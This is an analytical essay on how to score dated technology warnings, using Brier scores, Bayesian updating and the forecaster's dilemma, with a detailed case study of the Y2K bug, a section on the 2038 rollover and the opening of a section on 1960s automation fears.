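# Dated Warnings About Technology: Their Track Record and How to Communicate Urgency About AI

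## What a dated warning claims and how to score it

A dated warning is a public claim, made to prompt action, that a harm or a major change will come by a stated time. People have issued such warnings about computers for almost as long as computers have existed. In the 1960s American commentators warned that automation would soon leave millions without work. In the 1990s engineers warned that software around the world would fail on 1 January 2000. More recently researchers have put dates on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. Many of these researchers fear that AGI will come before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. They want to convey urgency to an audience that remembers earlier warnings whose dates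 have passed.

An expired date is a stated date that has passed without the predicted event. The opposite error, a late warning, gets less attention. It places an event later than it came or does not foresee it. An expired date can mean that people lost money and patience preparing for a harm that never arrived. After a late warning, people who expected ten years and got two have no time left to prepare. To tell which error a warner made, if any, readers first need to know what the warning claimed, which is often hard to determine.

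### The parts of a warning

A complete dated warning has five parts: an event, a date, a probability, a condition (usually some form of "unless we act") and a requested action. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, gave nearly all of these in December 2024. According to Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations*, he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI leading to human extinction within three decades, and said that only government regulation could force the big companies to do more safety research. The event is extinction, the date is about 2054, and the requested action is regulation. The condition is unclear, because Hinton's figure could be the risk if governments do nothing or the risk after allowing for whatever they will probably do.

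Warnings tend to lose details as they are repeated. In November 2026 two newspapers covered Hinton's message to an informal summit of European Union leaders. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) ran in the Irish Examiner under a headline with a "could" and an "if" but no date. A day earlier, the Danish tabloid B.T. had published *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), under a headline that translates as "AI will kill us in three years", which includes a date but omits the probability and the condition. Danes who remember that headline in late 2029 will count the expired date against Hinton, whatever odds he gave.

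The event in a dated warning needs as much care as the date, because warnings about technology often merge three events that can lie decades apart: a machine becomes able to do something, many people come to use it, and society feels the effect. Keenable's online timeline, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, includes forecasts by three car-industry executives. Carlos Ghosn promised self-driving cars by the end of the 2010s. Mark Fields promised cars without pedals on the streets by 2021. John Zimmer predicted that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. These claims differed greatly in scope. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but residents of those cities still own cars. Prices, regulators, insurers and habits also affect whether a working machine changes a city, and a forecaster can be right about the machine while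 knowing little about any of those.

### Median and modal dates

A forecaster who thinks in probabilities spreads belief over many years, then summarizes that spread for the public as a single number. This may be the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, or the modal date, which is the single most likely year. For technologies that have not arrived yet, the modal date is often earlier than the median, because the event cannot happen before today but could be delayed by decades.

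The invented forecast below, made at the start of 2026, shows how far apart they can be. The last column gives the forecaster's probabilities two years later if nothing has happened by then.

| Year | Chance the event comes in that year | Chance it has come by the end of that year | Chance for that year, if nothing has happened by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% | – |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% | – |
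| 2028 | 15% | 40% | 20% |
| 2029 | 10% | 50% | 13% |
| 2030 | 8% | 58% | 11% |
| 2031 | 6% | 64% | 8% |
| Later or never | 36% | – | 48% |

The modal date is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. If this forecaster says "my most likely year is 2027" and a newspaper prints "expert predicts 2027", readers will take this as a confident prediction, though the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the event won't happen by then. Something like this happened to the scenario *AI 2027*, whose title was a modal year. Its lead author's median was 2028 on publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for later comparing the old mode with a new median.

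The last column helps in interpreting revised forecasts. Once 2027 has passed without the event, the forecaster has to rescale the remaining 75% of the probability to 100%, which moves the median from the end of 2029 to late 2031. The forecaster has made no mistake and has learned only that the event did not happen in those two years. The median of an honest forecast of this shape moves later as long as the event has not happened, although the median of a badly wrong forecast would too.

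### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of an economist who, in many different years, puts the chance of a financial crisis at 10%. If the economist is calibrated, a crisis should follow in about a tenth of those years. Checking this takes many forecasts, which is why weather forecasters did it first. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast chance was between 80% and 100%, rain fell only half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecast chance was higher, so the forecasters had some skill, but they were overconfident.

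Calibration is not enough by itself. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten, and says "30%" every morning without looking out of the window, will be well calibrated and useless to anyone deciding about an umbrella. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a single number that would reward knowledge as well as honesty. In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give for a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

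(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters gave probabilities for AGI by the end of 2027 and it does not come. The one who said 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04. The one who said 80% scores 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times worse. If AGI does come, they swap scores. Anyone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

Brier complained that under the scoring systems of the time forecasters did better by "playing the system" than by writing down what they believed. Squaring the error removes that incentive. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and says so can expect an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Rounding down to zero to look sceptical and sound raises the expected penalty to 0.20, and announcing 80% to get people's attention raises it to 0.52. Reporting the probability one believes always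 gives the lowest expected penalty, and Waghmare and Ziegel call a score with this property "strictly proper". Such a score is useful for dated warnings because it penalises both the exaggeration that warners are under constant pressure to produce and the dismissal that sceptics are pushed towards.

A score means little without something to compare it with. Brier's own version of the formula adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", which doubles the numbers above. On that scale, ten Weather Bureau forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the Bureau's forecasters had skill. AGI has no past frequency to use as a baseline. The best one can do is to compare people who answered the same questions and prefer the one with the lower average score over many of them.

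When a forecaster has given probabilities for a range of dates, one can also compute a Brier score for every possible cut-off (by 2027, by 2028, and so on) and add them up. Statisticians call the total the continuous ranked probability score. If the forecaster names a single year, the score is the number of years by which the forecast missed. A forecast of 2026 for something that comes in 2040 scores fourteen, and so does a forecast of 2040 for something that comes in 2026. The full score can be computed only after the event happens, and until then only the cut-offs that have already passed can count.

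### What one expired date shows

An expired date should change how far people trust the forecaster, and probability theory fixes by how much. Suppose there are two models of AI progress, one putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 80% and the other at 20%, and that an observer trusts them equally, 50% each, and is sure that one of the two is right. The year ends without AGI. The first model had given that outcome a 20% chance and the second had given it 80%. By Bayes' rule the observer multiplies each prior by the matching chance and rescales:

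0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Trust in the first model falls from 50% to 20%, which is a large but fair drop for a single event. An observer who started with 90% trust would still have about 69%, which partly explains why believers and doubters can still disagree after the same date passes.

The forecaster who said 20% can be compared with a sceptic who gave the event no chance, again starting with equal trust in both. If the date passes without the event, trust in the forecaster falls from 50% to 44%, because the forecaster thought that outcome 80% likely and the sceptic thought it certain. No rival could have predicted the outcome better than the sceptic, so 6 percentage points is the most trust that someone who said 20% can lose from one expired date, if trust began equal. Five expired dates on unrelated questions, each forecast at 20%, would lower trust to about 25%. Five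 successive postponements of the same prediction are much weaker evidence, because one wrong assumption may lie behind all five.

We learn far more when the event does happen. If the sceptic had given it a 5% chance, trust in the sceptic over the 20% forecaster drops from 50% to 20%, the same drop as for the 80% model when its date passed without the event. Yet people seldom go back to check the forecast of a sceptic, who never announced a date.

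### Four questions

Most warnings in the historical record came without probabilities, so the Brier score is of little use on them. We can still judge them more crudely by checking whether each was right about the direction, date, size and cause of the change it predicted.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable's timeline marks this as a miss, because later public estimates at major companies were around 25% to 30%. Amodei was right that AI's share would rise and that better coding models would be the cause, but the date was wrong for the industry at large and the size was well off at the time. "Failed prediction" and "right direction, too much too soon" are both defensible summaries, but a listener would treat the next warning quite differently depending on which one they heard. The verdict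 also depends on which company is measured, because the share of AI-written code varies between companies.

Getting the direction wrong is a more serious error. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be reporting the end of the era of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. That year, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that helped set off the current AI boom.

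Asking about cause helps identify predictions that come true by accident. If someone had warned in 2015 that robots would put millions of Americans out of work by 2020, the warning would have been right about direction, date and size, because the COVID-19 pandemic had put millions out of work by April 2020. It would still have been worthless as a guide to how robots affect employment.

### Warnings that cannot be scored

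A warning with no date never expires, so no one can show that it was wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even when any one of them is unlikely. A good record built on vague statements therefore deserves little credit.

A missing probability is nearly as serious a problem, and the classic example is itself a dated warning. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had reviewed the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance of an attack, but the official had taken it to mean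 much less. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and found that they had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent. No attack came, so the warning's Brier score is 0.04 under the lowest estimate and 0.64 under the highest.

Kent's remedy was a short table that assigned numbers to words. "Almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12, down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. Kent reserved "possible", without modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct", for cases where nobody could estimate the odds. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted, and the table never became official. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Warnings about AI rely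 on "could" and "may", which Wark lists among the verbs that express probability less directly.

Conditions also make warnings hard to score. If someone warns of a disaster "unless we act", people act, and no disaster comes, the forecast remains untested. Observers may then succumb to the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been real, as many people came to believe about the Y2K computer bug. But a warner can also abuse the condition by crediting any action, however feeble, with preventing the disaster. Stating beforehand how much action would be enough avoids this problem. Other conditions are technical. Alan Turing's forecast about thinking machines depended on how much memory computers would have, so a scorer has to check the memory before marking the forecast.

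Hinton's extinction warning has a date and a probability, but it can be scored in 2054 only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who said 10% to 20% scores between 0.01 and 0.04, while one who said zero scores a perfect 0. Scoring extinction forecasts will therefore always favour whoever gave the lowest number, even if the risk was real and people were lucky. Scorers can only check such warnings against earlier, lesser events that the same reasoning predicts.

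### Lists of failures and the forecaster's dilemma

Lists of failed AI predictions are easy to find, and Keenable's is more careful than most. It has 29 entries, one per person, and gives a confidence level for each verdict. The statements date from 1950 to 2025, and every deadline had passed by 28 August 2026. In the heading, Keenable counts "12 of 29 named forecasters" as having missed a deadline that they set within the past decade. All 29 missed their deadlines, because the list includes only failed predictions, and the 12 are those who made theirs within the past decade. The heading therefore does not give a failure rate of 41%. Without a count of all dated predictions, including the correct ones, the list cannot show how often people who put dates on AI turn out to be wrong.

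Even perfectly calibrated forecasters would fill a list like this. Suppose a hundred people each give a 20% chance that a different event will happen by a certain date. If they are perfectly calibrated, about eighty of those dates will pass without the event, and a compiler could list eighty names. Keenable's own notes show how probabilities can be dropped when predictions are added to the list. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is included for what the notes call "a modal estimate, not a promise". Mark Zuckerberg and Marc Benioff are included for company goals, which executives set partly to motivate staff.

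The list contains almost no warnings that predicted an event later than it happened. Among the twelve recent entries, only Brooks erred by expecting too little. A collection of missed deadlines leaves out such errors because an event that comes early doesn't miss its deadline. But they do occur. In July 2022, according to the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on two standard tests of language models.

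The second selection problem works in the opposite direction, making people who sound alarms look more accurate than they are. After a disaster, journalists look for whoever predicted it and ask everyone else why they did not. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show how this affects the ranking of forecasters. They drew 10,000 outcomes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one. One forecaster knew the part of each outcome that was knowable in advance. Another knew nothing and always forecast zero. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives the average size of their errors, first over all outcomes and then over roughly the highest 5%.

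| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Ignorant | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist, who always exaggerates, scores badly across all outcomes but beats an honest forecaster when only extreme outcomes are counted. An outcome in the top 5% usually got there partly by unforeseeable luck, so an honest forecast falls short of it, and a constant exaggeration makes up the difference. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable but is strong when they are not, and the arrival of AGI is surely among the less predictable things people try to forecast.

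Real forecasters show the same pattern. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, used laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so more likely to be right when something extreme happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Lerch and colleagues also describe, found that the experts who got the most media attention tended to be less accurate.

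The dilemma can lead to severe punishment for forecasters who don't raise the alarm. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. The supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. A trial like that gives forecasters a strong reason to raise the alarm next time, whatever the evidence. Tichy points out that predicting a crisis carries little risk, since hardly anyone checks such a prediction in a year when the economy does well.

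Lerch and colleagues see scoring every forecast, whatever happened afterwards, as the only real remedy. Tichy adds that forecasts should be sorted by what the forecaster said, never by the outcome. A scorer would put all the 20% warnings in one group and all the 80% warnings in another, then count how many in each group came true. This is quick to do for weather forecasts, but the groups are small for warnings about technology, and most of those warnings were made without a stated probability.

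## The Y2K bug: a date fixed by the calendar

The engineers who warned about the Y2K bug (short for "year 2000") took their date from the calendar and had to guess only how much would break, unlike people who put dates on AGI or self-driving cars, who have to guess when the event will come. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 almost nothing seemed to go wrong. Some people still cite the bug as a disaster that hard work prevented, and others as a panic about nothing.

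### What happens when 99 becomes 00

In the 1960s programmers kept data on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer storage was expensive, so they wrote years with two digits and left out the "19". Alan Greenspan, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, was one of those programmers. He told Congress that it had never occurred to them that the programs would last more than a few years. His statement appears in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by an engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K work.

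Two-digit years cause no errors while every date falls in the same century. Before the rollover, Government Technology worked through the example of a program that finds the age of someone born in 1954 by subtracting 54 from the current year. In 1999 the answer is 99 − 54 = 45, but in 2000 it is 00 − 54 = −54. The program might then stop, print nonsense, or drop the minus sign and treat a 46-year-old as 54.

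Sorting goes wrong too, because 99 is larger than 00. On New Year's Day an automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the previous night's 11 p.m. news as the latest bulletin, according to *A Tale of Two Thousands* in Communications of the ACM. Other programs added 1 to 99 and printed the result after a fixed "19", producing the year 19100. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of one film.

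Programmers had two main ways to repair such code. They could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but meant changing the stored data and every program that shared it. Or they could use "windowing", which keeps two digits and adds a rule for interpreting them, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was cheaper, but the fault returns when dates pass the end of the window.

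The calendar fixed the date of the rollover, but not all the failures happened then. A program fails when it first has to process a date after 1999, and some programs process dates years ahead. In 1992 a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join a class of four-year-olds because she was born in "88". Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, had worked in 1986 for a bank whose new accounting software used two-digit years. In *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) he recalls his boss warning that the software would fail on 180-day deposits 180 days before the millennium, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on current accounts.

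The size of the damage was much harder to predict. Nobody knew how many programs would do something harmful with a wrong date, or whether one company's failure would bring down its customers. Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, were the least understood. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had cut the estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001%, according to the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

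### The warnings and their odds

The best-known warning came from Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant. He told Columbia Engineering that he had once set his computer's clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the computer off and waited. When he switched it back on, it showed the year as 1984. In September 1993, Computerworld magazine published his article "Doomsday 2000". He later told IT World Canada that the headline was not his, but it made him a doomsayer in the public mind.

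De Jager's warnings were conditional. *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997) describes a world with no air traffic, no traffic lights and no deliveries to shops, but it begins with the words "Unless they are fixed". In March 1999 he published "Doomsday Avoided", arguing that most companies were now fixing their systems. People rarely withdraw a dated warning before the date because they think its condition has been met.

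In July 1998 Anderson told a seminar at Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious disruption across Britain, such as a power cut of more than two days or a failure of the banking system. He gave a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as local failures of water or power, a 60% chance of disruption that reached Britain through business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. He described this view as fairly typical of engineers who worked on the bug. He also admitted that the possibility of chaos had played a part in his 1996 decision to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

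The most vocal economist was Edward Yardeni of Deutsche Bank, whose online *Y2K Book* (Yardeni, 1998) has a section headed "Recession Odds Are Rising". He put the chance of a global recession at 60% in a talk excerpted in American Banker's *How High a Penalty?*, and raised it to 70% in July 1998. American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause...* (1998) reports his warning that banks might trigger a recession by cutting off borrowers whose computers looked unready, and that the American economy could shrink by 5% over 12 to 24 months. By March 1999 he had lowered his estimate to 45%, partly because repairs had progressed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever* (1999).

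The predicted recession did not happen. The United States entered a recession in 2001, but it followed the collapse of internet shares, so it does not make the forecast correct. The table includes scores for both men, with the outcome in Britain counted as no measurable economic damage.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Stated chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, July 1998 | Serious national disruption in Britain | 5% | 0.00 |
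| Anderson, July 1998 | Lesser but significant disruption | 15% | 0.02 |
| Anderson, July 1998 | Disruption through failures abroad | 60% | 0.36 |
| Anderson, July 1998 | No measurable economic damage | 20% | 0.64 |
| Yardeni, 1998 | Global recession | 60% | 0.36 |
| Yardeni, July 1998 | Global recession | 70% | 0.49 |
| Yardeni, March 1999 | Global recession | 45% | 0.20 |

Anderson's forecast was good on the disaster at home but poor on trouble from abroad, which he could not inspect. Yardeni's two 1998 forecasts did worse than a forecast of 50% would have, and his March 1999 forecast did slightly better.

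Government economists were calmer. In November 1999 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* noted that many firms had already run into Y2K errors and fixed them quickly. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* later reported that Australia's Treasury had thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence among businesses and consumers. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a devastating worldwide recession, an honest answer that cannot be scored as right or wrong.

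The most extreme pessimists expected "the end of the world as we know it", a phrase common enough to have an acronym, TEOTWAWKI. Cleveland Scene summarized a Vanity Fair article that predicted a meltdown of power, water, hospitals and banks, followed by riots. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, ran a website that collected evidence for collapse, and LA Weekly thought it worth visiting even for readers who rejected his theology. These warnings rarely included probabilities. A more technical pessimist, the software engineer Edward Yourdon, told the Los Angeles Times in 1999 that about 15% of large software projects finish late and that repairs add roughly one new error per thousand lines of code.

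### The bill

Writers often put the worldwide cost at about $300 billion, as The Conversation does. That number resembles two older ones, and it is unclear which of them people are repeating. The first is the low end of a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner, which ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) explains that Gartner reached the high end by multiplying an estimated 575 billion lines of code by $1.10 a line. A rival firm, Input, started from the spending of the thousand largest corporations and arrived at $56 billion.

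The second possible basis for the common figure is the research firm IDC's estimate of $320 billion, including $134 billion in the United States. It is the better basis because IDC had surveyed 10,000 organisations in 17 countries, but it is still uncertain. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion and Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion, while a Newsweek journalist estimated $500 billion for the world. Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion and calls the estimate "not well evidenced". Some of the money bought computers that companies would have replaced soon anyway.

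IDC thought hype accounted for $70 billion of the cost, according to *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* (Barton). That is a little over a fifth of IDC's worldwide total.

### What still broke

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reported failures, though it could not verify each one or confirm that the bug had caused it. A fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a boiler pump failure in Russia's far east left 8,900 people without heat. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from some of its satellites for two to three hours.

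Official counts missed many incidents. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no problems to the international monitoring centre, although reliable news services had reported problems in all of them. Companies had no reason to publicize faults they could quietly fix.

The worst harm that Thomas describes came from a laboratory computer system used by nine British hospitals, which began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

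### The preparedness paradox

An American official who had worked on the Treasury's repairs told Nextgov (2007) that the objective had been "to have nothing happen", and that when nothing happened people saw it as hype. He was describing the preparedness paradox, in which successful repairs make the danger look imaginary. De Jager faced a harsher reaction after the quiet New Year. IT World Canada reported that he received hate mail and death threats, and that his wife asked him to take the "Y2K" licence plate off the car.

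The paradox also gives an excuse to anyone whose warning fails. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's Y2K effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if work on the problem had stopped two years earlier. He may have believed this, but a calm New Year among people who had made repairs could not show whether he was right.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an observer thinks the danger was equally likely to be real or imaginary, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing failures if it was real. If repaired systems then work normally, Bayes' rule lowers the observer's belief in the danger from 50% only to 47%, because that result was likely either way. Suppose also that a real danger would have left unrepaired systems only a 10% chance of working normally. If those systems work normally, belief falls from 50% to 9%, so almost all the information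 comes from the people who did not prepare.

### Countries and firms that did little

In 1999 the economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press that the bug might never cause trouble, so his scepticism was not hindsight. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italians repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British taskforce advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Those countries had little trouble, and so did small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare.

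Quiggin also used 1999 as an early test. Gartner had expected 35% of failures in that year, which implies roughly twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This is a good argument, though less decisive than it sounds. If critical failures occur independently, an average of three a year still produces a year with none about 5% of the time, so the absence of reported failures in 1999 could not rule out five or six in 2000. Repairs had also been under way for years by then, so 1999 could not show what would have happened without them.

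Quiggin concluded that most systems needed only "fix on failure", which means repairing faults when they appear. Institutions avoided this policy because a manager who waited and was wrong could be sued, while one who overspent could claim that the spending had prevented problems.

#### The reply

Defenders of the repair programme answer that countries and firms that did little still benefited from repairs made elsewhere, because a manufacturer's software fix reached customers in Milan as well as in Chicago. Thomas adds that late starters could catch up because repairs became much cheaper. They cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996, and experts expected more than $4 by 1998, but automated tools cut the price to a few cents. Multinationals also paid for work abroad. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget covered help for its Asian suppliers and overtime for staff supporting radio and paging networks in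 Italy, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

The Senate committee, which admitted it was surprised by the calm overseas, gave similar reasons. It thought Americans had known too little about other countries' computers and had underestimated both the repairs of the last two months and the influence of multinationals. Many of the late countries had also put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation, which worked better than expected, and some organisations set their clocks back.

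Spending figures support part of the reply. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations created with World Bank money, divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, using the lines as a rough measure of how much technology the country had to repair. Spending per line was $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela (reproduced in Thomas). Italy's spending was therefore substantial, at about half the American rate. The gap in total spending was probably wider, since Americans had done much of their work before 1999.

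Quiggin had anticipated the argument about borrowed repairs. He replied that if engineers had to check vast numbers of individual devices to make them safe, no country could have relied on repairs made abroad. And if borrowing worked, Australia could have borrowed too and saved much of its A$12 billion. The first point exposes an inconsistency in the official advice, which told people to check their fax machines and microwave ovens. The second is strong for a small country but cannot hold for everyone, because someone had to write the patches.

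In the invented example above, suppose that patches from elsewhere raised the chance of calm in a neglected system from 10% to 60%. Belief in the danger would then fall to about 38% instead of 9%. So how much the untreated cases prove depends on how far the patches spread.

#### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

The cleanest test would be to compare customers who installed a product's Y2K patch with customers who did not, counting both the failures and the cost of fixing them. Investigators would need to repeat this for packaged software, embedded chips and programs that companies had written themselves, which no outside patch could fix. No government seems to have done this. Australia's official account ran to 17 pages, and Quiggin found no cost-benefit analysis in it. The Senate committee judged the spending "justified", but it was in effect reviewing its own work because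 it had helped to promote the effort.

The reported failures give some limited evidence of what happened without the fixes. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning failed in government buildings for the same reason. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, and more than 15% of small businesses in France reported malfunctions. So the bug was real and patches mattered, but most of those who went without them faced a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

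Anderson's audit of Cambridge University, done before the rollover, suggests the same. The university has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which treat patients, run particle accelerators and house students. Its expensive machines, such as medical scanners, would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers had supplied. The university replaced some other systems that had no patch. None of these would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed the fault until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. Anderson concluded that small business owners who did nothing about the bug were probably behaving rationally.

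Large organisations with their own ageing code were different, and tests at some of them found faults. When the carmaker Chrysler set an assembly plant's clocks to 31 December 1999, the security system locked everyone in or out. The same test at a Swedish nuclear plant shut down the reactor. These tests do not show how long an unprepared company would have taken to recover. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% handled dates and that 4% of those had a problem, which comes to three or four devices. Kraft could not safely guess which ones, because a wrong reading might have left food undercooked.

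Repairs probably prevented serious trouble in banks, benefit systems and other large users of old custom software, but the warnings exaggerated the danger from embedded chips, small firms and chains of failure. The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Thomas accepts that consultants and others overstated the threat and that systems depended on each other less tightly than people had feared. Quiggin always made an exception for critical systems, and he grants in *Y2K*, his look back after 25 years, that programmers in large organisations had good reason to see their work as a success. They still disagree about how much of the money was wasted. The screening error also shows that "fix on failure" works only if someone notices the failure.

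### Scoring the engineers and the doomsayers

Engineers warned that programs with two-digit years would miscalculate around 2000 unless someone repaired them. They were right about what would go wrong and why, and anyone could reproduce the fault by changing a computer's clock. The date they gave was right for failures at the rollover, although many others came earlier. Their record on the scale of the problem is mixed. Engineers such as Anderson gave low odds of a national disaster but expected too much trouble from abroad, and the early estimates for embedded chips were far too high.

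The collapse warning used the same date and the same bug, which may be why people remember the two warnings as one. It was wrong about direction and size, because society did not break down or come close, and its date expired within hours. It was also wrong about the essential part of the cause, that each failed system would bring down the next. The preparedness paradox does not excuse it. People who predicted collapse cannot credit repairs for its absence because, as Quiggin notes, they argued that embedded chips could not be repaired without scrapping much of the world's infrastructure.

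They also had chances to reconsider when 1 January and 9 September 1999 passed without the widespread failures forecasters had predicted. Anderson took some reassurance from this, but Quiggin found that it had little effect on how seriously people took the main date, 1 January 2000.

### The 2038 rollover

Another rollover is due in 2038. Many computers run operating systems descended from Unix, which count time in seconds since the start of 1970. Older ones store the count as a signed 32-bit number, whose maximum is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. The count reaches that limit at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later it flips to a large negative number, which the computer interprets as a date in December 1901.

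Like Y2K, the 2038 problem has a certain date but uncertain damage, and programs that handle future dates will fail early. Software that calculates the end of a 25-year mortgage could have met the problem in 2013. The Senate committee did not expect pervasive trouble, because Y2K came from a habit programmers everywhere shared, while 2038 involves a limitation of particular systems. That reasoning is weaker now that descendants of Unix run phones, routers and most web servers, but newer systems mostly use 64-bit counts, which will last for about 290 billion years. The doubtful cases are old embedded devices that nobody updates. Governments that want better evidence than they got in 2000 could choose a sample of these devices beforehand, leave unrepaired those whose failure would do no harm, and record how many fail and how long they take to fix.

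## The automation alarm of the 1960s: a trend read from a few years of data

The people who warned in the 1960s that automation would end full employment based their forecast on a few years of American statistics rather than a known date. Output per worker was rising quickly while unemployment stayed high, and they assumed that both would continue. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, the lowest annual rate since the Korean War. A government commission had meanwhile published a calmer forecast, but its figures for 1975 also turned out to be flawed.

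### Wiener's ten to twenty years

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave an early and influential warning in an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things use feedback to control themselves. According to Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018), he told Reuther that he had refused to advise a company on automating jobs, and guessed that "a critical situation" would arise in ten to twenty years. He added that large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years if a war forced employers to replace workers who had joined the armed forces.

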